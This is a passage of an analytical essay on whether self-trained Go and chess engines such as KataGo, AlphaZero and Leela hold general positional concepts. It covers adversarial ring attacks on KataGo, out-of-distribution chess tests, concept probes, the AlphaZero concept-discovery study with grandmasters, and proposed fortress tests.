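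### Attempts to train the error away

Several attempts at defence give some evidence on whether a correction spreads to similar cases. In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions containing rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won only about 6 per cent of its games against the network without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent against the new network at a search budget of 4,096. It still attacked a ring, but built it at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

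Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to use later KataGo networks, trained on many more hand-picked positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, trained from scratch on its own games. They estimated that this program played at the level of the best human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move.

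Each defence worked against old attacks but failed against a newly trained one. The table's figure of 27 per cent for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Search budget of the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
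| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, with many stones open to capture | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

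The defences made attacks harder and more computationally demanding, and one attack almost stopped working at larger compute budgets. But people see little difference between these rings and can tell a novice how to defend against all of them, while the program trained against them for nine rounds still lost to the next variant. This would be expected if training had corrected the network's responses to particular kinds of ring without giving it a rule that covers them all.

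The transformer's losses to ring attacks also rule out an explanation proposed by KataGo's developer, that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging life that breaks down on large groups. Such a method might fail on a ring if the same information travelled all the way round and returned as though it came from other stones. But attention lets a transformer pass information directly between distant points, and at a budget of 512 it still lost 2.5 per cent of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose.

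KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings vary in size, in the kind of eye they have, in the state of the group inside and in the number of liberties on each side, so there are many combinations. Ordinary races between groups vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them and very few rings. What the network learns from ordinary races evidently doesn't transfer well enough to rings.

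Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones, predicting that it can capture one back. The superko rule, which bans repeating an earlier whole-board position, then forbids the recapture. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at a budget of 512, well above the 64 that the researchers consider enough for superhuman play. The network's input marks moves that superko forbids, but KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule applies. He suggests that the network has overgeneralised, since the shape is harmless in nearly every real game. The error lies only two or three moves ahead, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

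It is unclear how vulnerable today's programs are to the attack. KataGo's download page *Extra Networks* mentions training against particular blind spots, which continued through 2025, but doesn't name circular groups as one of them. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. Nobody seems to have published a test of the attack on networks from 2025 or 2026.

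KataGo judges most positions far better than any person, but a few worse than a beginner. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game with two extra stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, he said that people simply cannot beat such programs in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Pelrine, however, had given a KataGo program nine stones and won. He and Shin played different versions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

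### Altered chess positions

Researchers have tested chess networks more directly by composing positions that the training data could not have contained. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They trained it on positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected from human games, after removing every position that only a pawn promotion could produce, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They let the network choose among all moves, legal or not, to see whether it had learned the rules.

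They then gave it the kinds of position they had removed, along with other unusual ones. Some positions came from Chess960, a chess variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Others came from an artificial set in which White had up to 15 knights and 4 rooks.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
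| Normal puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had never seen a board with 15 knights, yet it chose a legal move nine times out of ten on boards of this kind. It must have learned how pieces move independently of which pieces usually stand together. The quality of its moves varied much more. Boards with many knights and rooks allow dozens of legal moves, so matching Stockfish 2 per cent of the time is probably close to chance.

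The other falls in quality are harder to interpret, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves a position offers. A player with three queens can often win in many ways, but a winning move counts as a miss if it differs from Stockfish's. A Chess960 game also begins with many reasonable moves. About 20 moves are legal, so a random one would match Stockfish's first choice about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the network. For positions with extra pieces, agreement falls from 39.5 per cent for Stockfish's top three moves to 37.1 per cent for its top five, which is impossible if both figures cover the same positions.

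Puzzles give the fairest comparison because they normally have only one good move at each step. The network found every move in 58.8 per cent of puzzles, but this fell to 54.7 per cent when the positions contained promoted pieces. This small drop suggests that much of the network's tactical skill carries over to material it had never seen.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games of Chess960 and of Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network adapted its play to some extent but did worse than engines that search, even though Stockfish played only at its five weakest settings. The gap was smaller against Lichess users. An engine that searches can work out the consequences of an unfamiliar arrangement during the game, but this network has to rely on what it learned from familiar ones.

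### Reading concepts in Chess960

Legal moves and puzzles are weak evidence about positional concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests six of these concepts in Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, checking whether probes that work on normal positions also work in Chess960. The concepts, which include knight outposts, control of the centre and open lines, come from a set of 1,500 expert-selected positions. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

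The researchers probed four of the network's 18 layers with three types of probe. On normal positions, the best probes were about 80 to 85 per cent accurate in layers 2 and 5. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. The next table compares the best accuracy on normal positions with the accuracy of probes trained on normal positions and tested on Chess960. Both columns use the best-performing type, a linear probe that relies on few activations.

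| Concept | Normal chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The researchers conclude from the drop in probe accuracy on unfamiliar positions that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks conceptual understanding. Their data do not support so strong a conclusion. They put the drop at 10 to 20 per cent, but across all three types of probe it ranges from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Most of the accuracy above chance remains, which would be surprising if the network had only memorised normal positions.

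The probe's low accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that the network fails to represent the concepts. If the probe relies partly on where the other pieces tend to stand when there is an outpost in normal chess, it could do worse in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained new probes on Chess960 positions. Accuracy stayed low, and for several concepts it fell further, which they attribute to the positions being harder for the network. But 240 positions are very few for training a probe, so the small sample could also explain the result.

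### Missing, narrow or unlike ours

Only the Go results concern self-trained networks. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tseng and colleagues' transformer all learned from self-play, although KataGo also receives some hand-designed inputs. Both chess networks learned by imitating Stockfish, so their failures are weaker evidence about AlphaZero or Leela. The closest result for a self-trained chess network is that Leela estimates White's chances as low in composed problems with a forced mate.

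KataGo could hardly beat the best players in the world without some concept of life, since most fighting in Go is about which groups live, so its failures do not show that it lacks the concept entirely. Tseng and colleagues make a more limited claim, that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. But a comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that the network does respond to the shape. They took positions containing a ring and broke it by changing or moving one or two stones, while keeping the groups' liberties, their life or death and the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

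Inside the network, a few channels in layer 26 also differed sharply between the boards, whereas changing a stone in an already broken ring had no such effect. Training against the attack altered the same channels. Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing these channels would change the evaluation, so the channels may reflect the mistake without causing it. Even so, the network evidently distinguishes an intact ring from a broken one and mistakenly treats the difference as relevant to whether the group lives.

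The remaining possibilities are that KataGo has a narrow concept of life or one unlike ours. A narrow concept would depend on liberties and eyes, as the human one does, but would work only for shapes common in training. A concept unlike ours would sort groups by some other feature that happens to agree with life in ordinary games. The repeated failures on new rings fit a narrow concept. The comparison of nearly identical boards fits a concept unlike ours, because the human concept gives the same verdict on both boards. KataGo's concept may well be partly narrow and partly unlike ours. Its training penalises a wrong verdict only in positions that occur in its games, and it almost never builds rings against itself, so training will not correct a criterion that works in the other positions.

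A strong human player's first impression of a group may be just as narrow, since it also comes from experience of common shapes. But the player also knows the definition of life and can count the liberties of an unfamiliar group. KataGo can check its network's initial evaluation only by tree search, which uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

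## Concepts that people did not have

If KataGo classifies groups by something other than liberties and eyes, a probe for the human concept of life would score poorly on its network. To train a probe for KataGo's own concept, researchers would need positions labelled according to that concept, which they can't produce without a definition of it.

A poor probe score can mean that a network lacks a concept or that it has a different one from the one tested. Suppose a chess network tracks how quickly each side can move its pieces from one wing to the other, which none of Stockfish 8's evaluation terms measures. Probes for mobility and space would each pick up part of this and score modestly. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network has no general concept of active pieces, when it has one that chess players have not named.

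McGrath and colleagues had found unlabelled patterns in AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) went further, searching AlphaZero's network for ideas that nobody had named and then trying to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful and contains nothing irrelevant. They count a concept as useful if another player, human or machine, can learn it and apply it to new positions.

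### Directions that separate good lines from inferior ones

Schut and colleagues found candidate concepts by comparing lines from AlphaZero's own search:

1. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself and kept 3,974 positions in which the final version and one 75 rating points weaker chose different moves. These positions should involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
2. They ran the tree search on each position and took the line it preferred, to a depth of 5 or 10 half-moves, along with inferior lines that had clearly lower values or fewer visits.
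3. They ran the network on every position in these lines and recorded the activations of one layer.
4. They solved for a direction in the activations that separates the preferred line from the inferior ones at every depth.

Write z⁺(t) for the activations after t half-moves of the preferred line, z⁻(t) for those after t half-moves of an inferior line, and v for the direction, which is a list of one weight per activation. The method minimises

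|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every depth t

The sum pushes most weights to zero, as in the sparse probes. When the preferred line was good because it prevented something, the researchers reversed the inequality. For ideas that concern only one player, they used only every second position.

A list of zeros would satisfy all these inequalities and have the smallest possible sum, so the formula as printed needs another condition. The following invented example requires a difference of at least 1 and uses a layer with three activations.

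| Depth | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, −3, 1 |

The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). It scores the preferred line at 1.5 at depth 1 and 2 at depth 2, and the inferior line at 0.5 and 1. The middle activation gets no weight because it favours the preferred line at depth 1 and the inferior line at depth 2.

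In the real network, a layer has 16,384 activations, while a line of ten half-moves gives at most about 50 inequalities. Some direction will almost always satisfy them, even if it only detects that a bishop stands on a particular square in the preferred line. A direction that means "this side is winning" would usually work too, because search selects lines with higher values. Finding a direction is therefore very weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues expected many of their candidates to be familiar ideas or to apply to only one position, and they used two filters to remove these.

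The researchers also tested the method on concepts with labels. For 14 strategic themes, such as knight outposts and open files, the directions from layer 19 satisfied the inequalities in 92 per cent of new cases, compared with 76 per cent for Stockfish's terms. Adding a theme's direction to the activations could help the policy head solve more puzzles on that theme, and the more accurate directions helped more. The method can therefore find directions that influence play, but the researchers did not report this test for the unlabelled directions.

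### Teaching another network

The teachability filter tests whether a network can learn anything general from the positions a direction selects. The teacher is the final AlphaZero, and the student is the most recent earlier version whose first choice matches the teacher's in less than 20 per cent of those positions. Schut and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

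This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. In the paper's examples, a student trained on a concept's positions improved much more on new positions of that kind than one trained on random positions did, and it also improved somewhat on random positions.

The filter is a good safeguard against accidental directions. A direction that detected a stray bishop would select positions with little in common, and one that represented "winning" would select positions much like a random sample. But the positions that pass may share something narrow, such as a pawn structure from one opening. Schut and colleagues also do not say whether they kept positions from the same game together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, a student could do well on test positions because they closely resemble its training positions.

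### Filtering for novelty

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from each set of games and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the human positions covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. The inputs covered 730 directions for the human positions and 728 for AlphaZero's, so AlphaZero's boards were not more varied.

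They then tried to reconstruct each candidate v from the k main directions in each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A candidate passed only if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This removed 27.1 per cent of the candidates that had passed the teachability filter, leaving less than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

A concept that passes the test is novel only in the sense that positions from human games tend not to produce its direction in AlphaZero's network. Players may still know the idea but rarely get to use it. The test also favours AlphaZero's games, because the candidate directions came from positions in those games. Even so, more than a quarter of the remaining candidates failed.

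### The grandmaster study

Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues report their results anonymously. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each phase:

1. For two hours, the player chose moves in 12 or 16 positions and explained the choices.
2. For one hour, the player studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
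3. For two hours, the player chose moves in the same number of new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move and did not give wrong reasons for it in their comments. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers.

| Player | Before study | After study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
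| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 points |

Together, the four players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. All four improved, but this would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse. Nearly half of the extra correct answers came from one player.

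The final positions were new, so remembered solutions cannot explain the grandmasters' improvement, but general practice could. By the last phase, each player had spent three hours on these puzzles and had seen that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet move to a direct attack. A player could use that knowledge to guess more of its moves without learning any particular concept. The study had no comparison group for the grandmasters, though it did have one for the student networks, trained on random AlphaZero positions.

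The final positions may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, and they do not report matching the two sets for difficulty or swapping them between players. But their scoring may understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the last phase and then chose another.

Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of chess knowledge. In one drawn position, AlphaZero pushed a pawn and forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer one drawing move over another. The study is therefore modest evidence that strong players can learn to anticipate AlphaZero's moves, and weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts behind the directions.

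### New ideas or new combinations

The players' comments make it clearer what the directions select. One concept involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position for this concept, White can develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The grandmaster had played the bishop straight to e3, but called the detour "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's lines.

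The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. In one line, White gives up the queen four moves later for a knight and a bishop and has the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Schut and colleagues note that people already use bishop moves to provoke weaknesses, and suggest that the new element is connecting this with a long-term queen sacrifice. The player who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four moves beforehand and two of four afterwards.

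In a position that illustrates another concept, White's queen and rooks seem well placed to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn on h5. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but notes that it is hard to label without oversimplifying.

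One concept that did not transfer was about playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in a position illustrating it before studying AlphaZero's lines, but missed a similar advance in another position after studying them.

These ideas are mostly positional. They concern space, piece placement and preventing the opponent's plans, although many of them work only because of a tactic. The positional emphasis partly reflects how Schut and colleagues chose the positions. They discarded positions where AlphaZero's prediction of the result changed during the line, and they did not require the best move to be much better than the others, because that would have left mainly tactical positions.

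A grandmaster would recognise most of the elements in the examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position, and that it gives less weight to material and to rules such as securing the king early. If so, the study found unfamiliar combinations and priorities more than wholly new concepts.

### Knowledge in the network or in the whole system

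The directions are in the network's activations, but the lines that define them come from tree search. Each inequality compares positions that the search has already reached. The network may respond differently to these positions because it detects a good position once it is on the board, as the value head detected the trapped queen in the poisoned pawn example. It could do this without representing the idea in the position where the search starts and the player has to choose a move.

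Some of the evidence does point to the network. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters only positions in which the policy head ranked a different move first at the end of training than it had earlier, so late training had changed the network's own top choice. The student networks also learned to choose the teacher's moves in one forward pass.

But AlphaZero found its solutions to the grandmasters' puzzles using searches of up to 10,000 simulations, and the study does not report how often the policy head finds them without search. The results are best read as describing the network and search together, as Schut and colleagues intended. They show that the combined system has ideas that can surprise grandmasters, and that a network can learn to play some of them without search. The study does not show that the discovered directions determine the network's moves, or that the network represents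 a whole manoeuvre before playing the first move.

### Motifs found without looking inside

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) look for concepts without using activations. Their motifs are short computer programs that return true or false for a position. A language model proposes them one at a time. In chess, they test each motif on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly worse. They keep a motif if it is true at least one percentage point more often in the better positions and does not largely duplicate another. The motif for being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones.

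To explain why one move is better than another, the method selects up to three motifs that are usually true in positions following the better move and false in positions following the weaker one. Press and Golubev then test each motif on 24 new positions. Eight follow the better move and keep the advantage, eight follow the weaker move, and eight follow the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy in any of these three groups. A superficial rule such as "Black has a pawn on d6" tends to fail on the last group, whose positions look much like those in the first.

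When eight language models proposed explanations directly, their average scores ranged from 3 to 17 per cent in chess and from 5 to 25 per cent in Go. With discovered motifs, the ranges rose to 17–30 per cent in chess and 15–31 per cent in Go.

A rule that answered at random on each board would average about 35 per cent on this measure, because it would be right about half the time in each group. These scores therefore do not mean that the motifs explain almost a third of the engine's decisions. Real rules can score lower than random ones, because they often give the same answer on similar boards and so fail a whole group. The motifs beat direct explanations, but they separate these positions poorly. Fifteen titled chess players preferred the motif explanations in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes 50 per cent.

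Most of the motifs are positional. Press and Golubev tested them only on quiet positions, with no check or obvious material tactic on the board. In the two most successful chess sets, 42 per cent of motifs involve king safety or pressure on the king, 36 per cent involve advanced pawns and 32 per cent involve mobility. Pins appear in 8 per cent and forks in 2 per cent, but favourable exchanges appear in 26 per cent. The Go motifs include estimates of territory and comparisons of groups with few liberties.

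Few of these motifs would be new to a strong player, which is unsurprising because language models learn from what people write. One of the more unusual ones compares the share of each side's legal moves that would risk losing the moved piece. Press and Golubev do not claim that their motifs reproduce an engine's internal reasoning, and their chess engine is Stockfish, which is not a self-trained system. For Go they used KataGo, but only its evaluations and moves.

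The low scores could mean that short rules cannot capture a modest positional advantage, or that the method chooses the wrong rules. Press and Golubev found that picking the best motif for each chess position from all eight models, with the answers known, would raise the average score to 66 per cent. They take this as a sign that better selection could help. But picking the best of 24 random rules in the same way would give about 60 per cent, so the result is only weak evidence that the right motifs are in the collection.

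## Tests that separate positional judgement from search

A self-trained system might play quiet positions well for any of three reasons. Its network may compute general features, such as an unbreakable defence, that apply even to arrangements absent from its training. It may instead store a great many particular arrangements with a judgement for each. Or the network may give only rough guidance, while tree search provides most of the system's strength. Few experiments so far were designed to distinguish between these explanations, so most results fit more than one.

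All three hypotheses can be partly true. A network could have a general concept of king safety but only a stock of patterns for pawn structures, and still need search for both. A useful test therefore covers one concept at a time, with each hypothesis's predictions written down beforehand.

| Test | General concepts | Stock of patterns | Mainly tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress pairs, network alone | Right in familiar and unfamiliar fortresses | Right only in familiar ones | Wrong in both |
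| Fortress pairs, growing search budget | Little change | Little change in familiar ones, slow gains in others | Gains only where search reaches the break or a draw |
| Help-mates after retraining | No clear prediction | Success only on arrangements like those in the retraining set | Little success without tree search |
| Pattern withheld from training | Network still judges it correctly | Network misjudges it | Network also misjudges patterns it trained on, and search corrects some |
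| Concept erased, quiet positions | Worse play wherever the concept matters | Worse play in some arrangements only | Little loss once search is on |
| Probe with confounds controlled | Accurate even without the concept's usual companions | Accurate only with them | No clear prediction |

Playing strength is missing from the table because all three hypotheses predict that the whole system plays well.

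### A fortress and its broken partner

In most positions, a lasting advantage eventually leads to a gain of material or mate, so a deep enough search reaches the same verdict as good judgement. In a fortress, however, the side with extra material can never convert it into a win. Every continuation leads to more positions in which that side is ahead, so a search that evaluates positions mainly by material keeps returning the same favourable score.

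In one test position, Black has only a king, on h8, and White has a king on f5, a bishop on d3 and a pawn on h5. White is a bishop and a pawn ahead but cannot win. The pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square, and the bishop moves only on light squares, so White can't drive the black king out of the corner. If the pawn is on g5 instead, White wins, because the pawn promotes on g8, a light square that the bishop can control. The material is the same in both positions, and tablebases can confirm both results.

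Endings like this are common, so a network could have stored them. The test should therefore also include fortresses that hardly ever arise in self-play. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives several. In one drawn position, White's pawns trap Black's king, knight and two bishops in a corner, while a third black bishop moves freely. White wins if the free bishop is removed, but Black wins if the trapped bishop on c8 is removed instead, because the other trapped pieces can then get out. A system that counted material would raise White's chances after either change.

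A full version of the test would run as follows:

1. Collect fortresses from several families, such as blocked pawn chains and shut-in kings, and count how often each family occurs in the training games.
2. For each fortress, make a partner by moving one pawn so that the defence breaks, and a control by moving one pawn so that it still holds.
3. Check the results with tablebases where seven or fewer pieces remain, and elsewhere with long engine analysis and strong players.
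4. Give the network no earlier positions, and set its move counter to zero.
5. Record the value output at search budgets of 1, 10, 100 and so on, up to a million.

The move counter matters because a game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. In a real game, the network might predict a draw because the counter in its input is already at 40, even if it hasn't detected the fortress.

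Let E be the stronger side's expected score, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The right answer is 0.5 for the fortress and 1 for its broken partner, so

gap = E(broken) − E(fortress)

should be 0.5. The hypotheses predict these gaps:

| Hypothesis | Familiar pairs, budget of 1 | Unfamiliar pairs, budget of 1 | Unfamiliar pairs, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concepts | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
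| Stock of patterns | Near 0.5 | Near 0 | Small unless the break is close |
| Mainly tree search | Near 0 | Near 0 | Grows as search reaches the break or a draw |

A reasonable standard is that a network passes if, at a budget of one, E is within 0.2 of the right answer for both positions in most unfamiliar pairs and hardly changes in the controls. The test should score pairs because a network that evaluated every blocked position as a draw would get half of the positions right but none of the pairs. The margin should be below 0.25 because an output of 0.75 is within 0.25 of both answers.

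Success on this test would show that the network can judge fortresses it was not trained on. It would not fully rule out look-ahead within the forward pass, but a fortress has no forced line to calculate, so the kind of look-ahead found in Leela is an unlikely explanation.

### What engines do in fortresses

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, ran two leading engines of the time, Rybka and Houdini, on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual, at search depths from 2 to 20 half-moves. In all 12, the evaluation practically stopped changing beyond a certain depth. In another fortress, where White has a queen against a bishop, Rybka's evaluation stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 at every depth. In a won position, the evaluation normally keeps rising as the search gets closer to the win, so Guid and Bratko propose a flat evaluation as a sign of a fortress.

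Guid and Bratko's own examples show why a flat evaluation is not enough to identify a fortress. In one position that looks like a fortress, White can break through by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka's normal search did not recommend the sacrifice even at 30 half-moves, but it ranked the move first at 17 when Guid and Bratko made it compute an exact value for every legal move. An older version of Rybka gave the same score, 4.92, to every won position with a king and rook against a king, at any depth of four half-moves or more. Searching ten half-moves ahead, it failed to win 19 of 100 such endings. A flat evaluation therefore shows only that the search found no way to make progress, and the broken partner is needed to tell whether there was one. Guid and Bratko also call for a much larger set of test positions.

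Zahavy and colleagues have come closest to providing a test that separates positional judgement from search. Their "Penrose set" has 53 positions. It is named after two positions that the physicist Roger Penrose devised to show a difference between people and computers. Many positions in the set are variants of each other with pieces added or removed. A program scores a point if its evaluation after searching is within 0.25 of the right value, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1.

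| Program | Search per position | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, short training | 1 million simulations | 3.6% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 1 million simulations | 40.9% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 100 million simulations | 45.3% |
| Stockfish 15 | 2 minutes | 42.3% |
| Stockfish 15 | 20 minutes | 56.6% |
| Crystal | 2 minutes | 54.5% |
| Crystal | 20 minutes | 58.5% |

AlphaZero got only about two more positions right with a hundred times more search, but about 20 more with fuller training. This suggests that the network's judgement limits its performance here, as it did when KataGo misjudged circular groups. Stockfish gained more from extra time. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with handwritten code for detecting fortresses, had a large lead over Stockfish at two minutes, but the lead had nearly disappeared at twenty. Crystal also discards fewer lines during search,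 so the fortress code may not explain all of its lead. Still, this suggests that ten times as much search can sometimes make up for a missing concept.

None of these scores is good. Zahavy and colleagues list 46 of the 53 positions as draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would score 87 per cent. The set is less useful than matched pairs because a high score could come from a general leaning towards draws.

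The published scores combine the network with its search, and Zahavy and colleagues show the value head's own output for only a few positions. One is a drawn position in which White has only two legal king moves. The value head of the AlphaZero with short training predicted a win for White, and search corrected this to a draw. So search can recognise some fortresses, perhaps most easily when there are few moves to try. In Penrose's original position, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four pawns but cannot break through, so the position is a draw. The same value head predicted a win for White, and search changed this to a loss.

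Another test is to add idle pieces to a fortress, which gives the search more moves to examine without changing the result. A system with a general concept of a fortress should judge the crowded version the same way, while a system that depends on search should do worse.

Zahavy and colleagues also describe earlier work by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who added or removed pieces in fortress positions and ran several Leela networks on the altered positions. After a million simulations, even the best network failed on some of them, often because the search had barely explored the right move. In others, Leela found the right move but evaluated the position incorrectly, which a test that scores only moves would count as a success.

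An engine can even defend a fortress perfectly while rating it as lost. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* gives the example of a 1979 game in which the program CHESS 4.8 had a far-advanced pawn against a queen, evaluated its position as hopeless and drew anyway. The article's preferred test is a position in which the right move depends on recognising the fortress. White, already far behind in material, has to sacrifice a bishop and then lock the board with a series of pawn moves. A program that misses the fortress has no reason to give up the bishop. Researchers could add such positions to the value test to check whether the network's evaluation affects its choice of move.

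### A fortress, a trapped rook and a king walk

Monroe and Chalmers present three positions as evidence that their largest Leela network has a humanlike understanding of chess. One is the fortress that Stockfish rated as an easy win, with an evaluation that stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. In a single forward pass, the network predicted a draw and gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent. We would expect this result without search if the network had a general concept of a fortress. But the test has no matching position in which the fortress fails, and the position comes from a real game, so the earlier moves and the fifty-move counter may have helped the network.

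Monroe and Chalmers did test their second position against a comparison position. In the original, Black can trap a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4, because White's own pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. For the comparison, they removed the b2 pawn and ran the network again.

| Position | Black wins | Draw | White wins | Probability of the pawn push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn on b2 | 40.3% | 54.1% | 5.6% | 37% |
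| No pawn on b2 | 17.1% | 77.7% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

Black's expected score falls from 0.67 to 0.56, even though removing the pawn improves Black's material balance. Both outputs therefore depend on whether the rook can escape. This is strong evidence against simple material counting, but weaker evidence for a general concept of a trapped piece, because a stored pattern with a rook on b3 and a pawn on b2 would produce the same change. The test needs other pieces trapped in other parts of the board, including places where pieces seldom get trapped. In the original game, Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions but evaluated its own position as worse only several moves later, so this was probably not a short tactic.

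The third is a famous king walk by Nigel Short against Jan Timman. White's king leaves its shelter with most of the pieces still on the board and goes to h2, g3, f4 and g5 to join the attack. The network picks the right move at each of the four turns. It trained on self-play games, so it had not memorised this one. But, as with the knight's route to f5, it could find the walk one step at a time without representing the destination. A matched test would alter the position so that the king is no use on g5, and check whether the network still chooses the first step to h2.

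Monroe and Chalmers chose all three positions as showcases, so a fair set would also include positions that favour search. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Stockfish solved Plaskett's puzzle, a very difficult composed problem, much more efficiently than Leela. If Leela's network did better in unfamiliar fortresses and Stockfish in long tactics, a general difference in strength could not explain both results.

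### Retraining on help-mates

To find out whether Leela calculates inside a forward pass, the forum commenter p.b. suggested retraining it on help-mates, in which the defender cooperates in getting mated. A network trained on normal games has learned how the pieces move and what checkmate looks like, but it has learned to predict replies that resist mate.

Researchers would train new output stages on help-mates while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so that any success had to come from computations it already performed. They would then test the network on mating patterns left out of this training. They would compare its results with those of an untrained network of the same design and one trained only to predict legal moves.

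p.b. expected retraining to work much better if the network had learned a general look-ahead procedure. Jenner also expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than a new network would, but thought that most of the benefit would come from something closer to pattern recognition. Fast learning therefore cannot decide between them. Success on the omitted patterns would be more informative, especially if activation patching showed that the choice of move depended on the squares of the later, cooperative moves.

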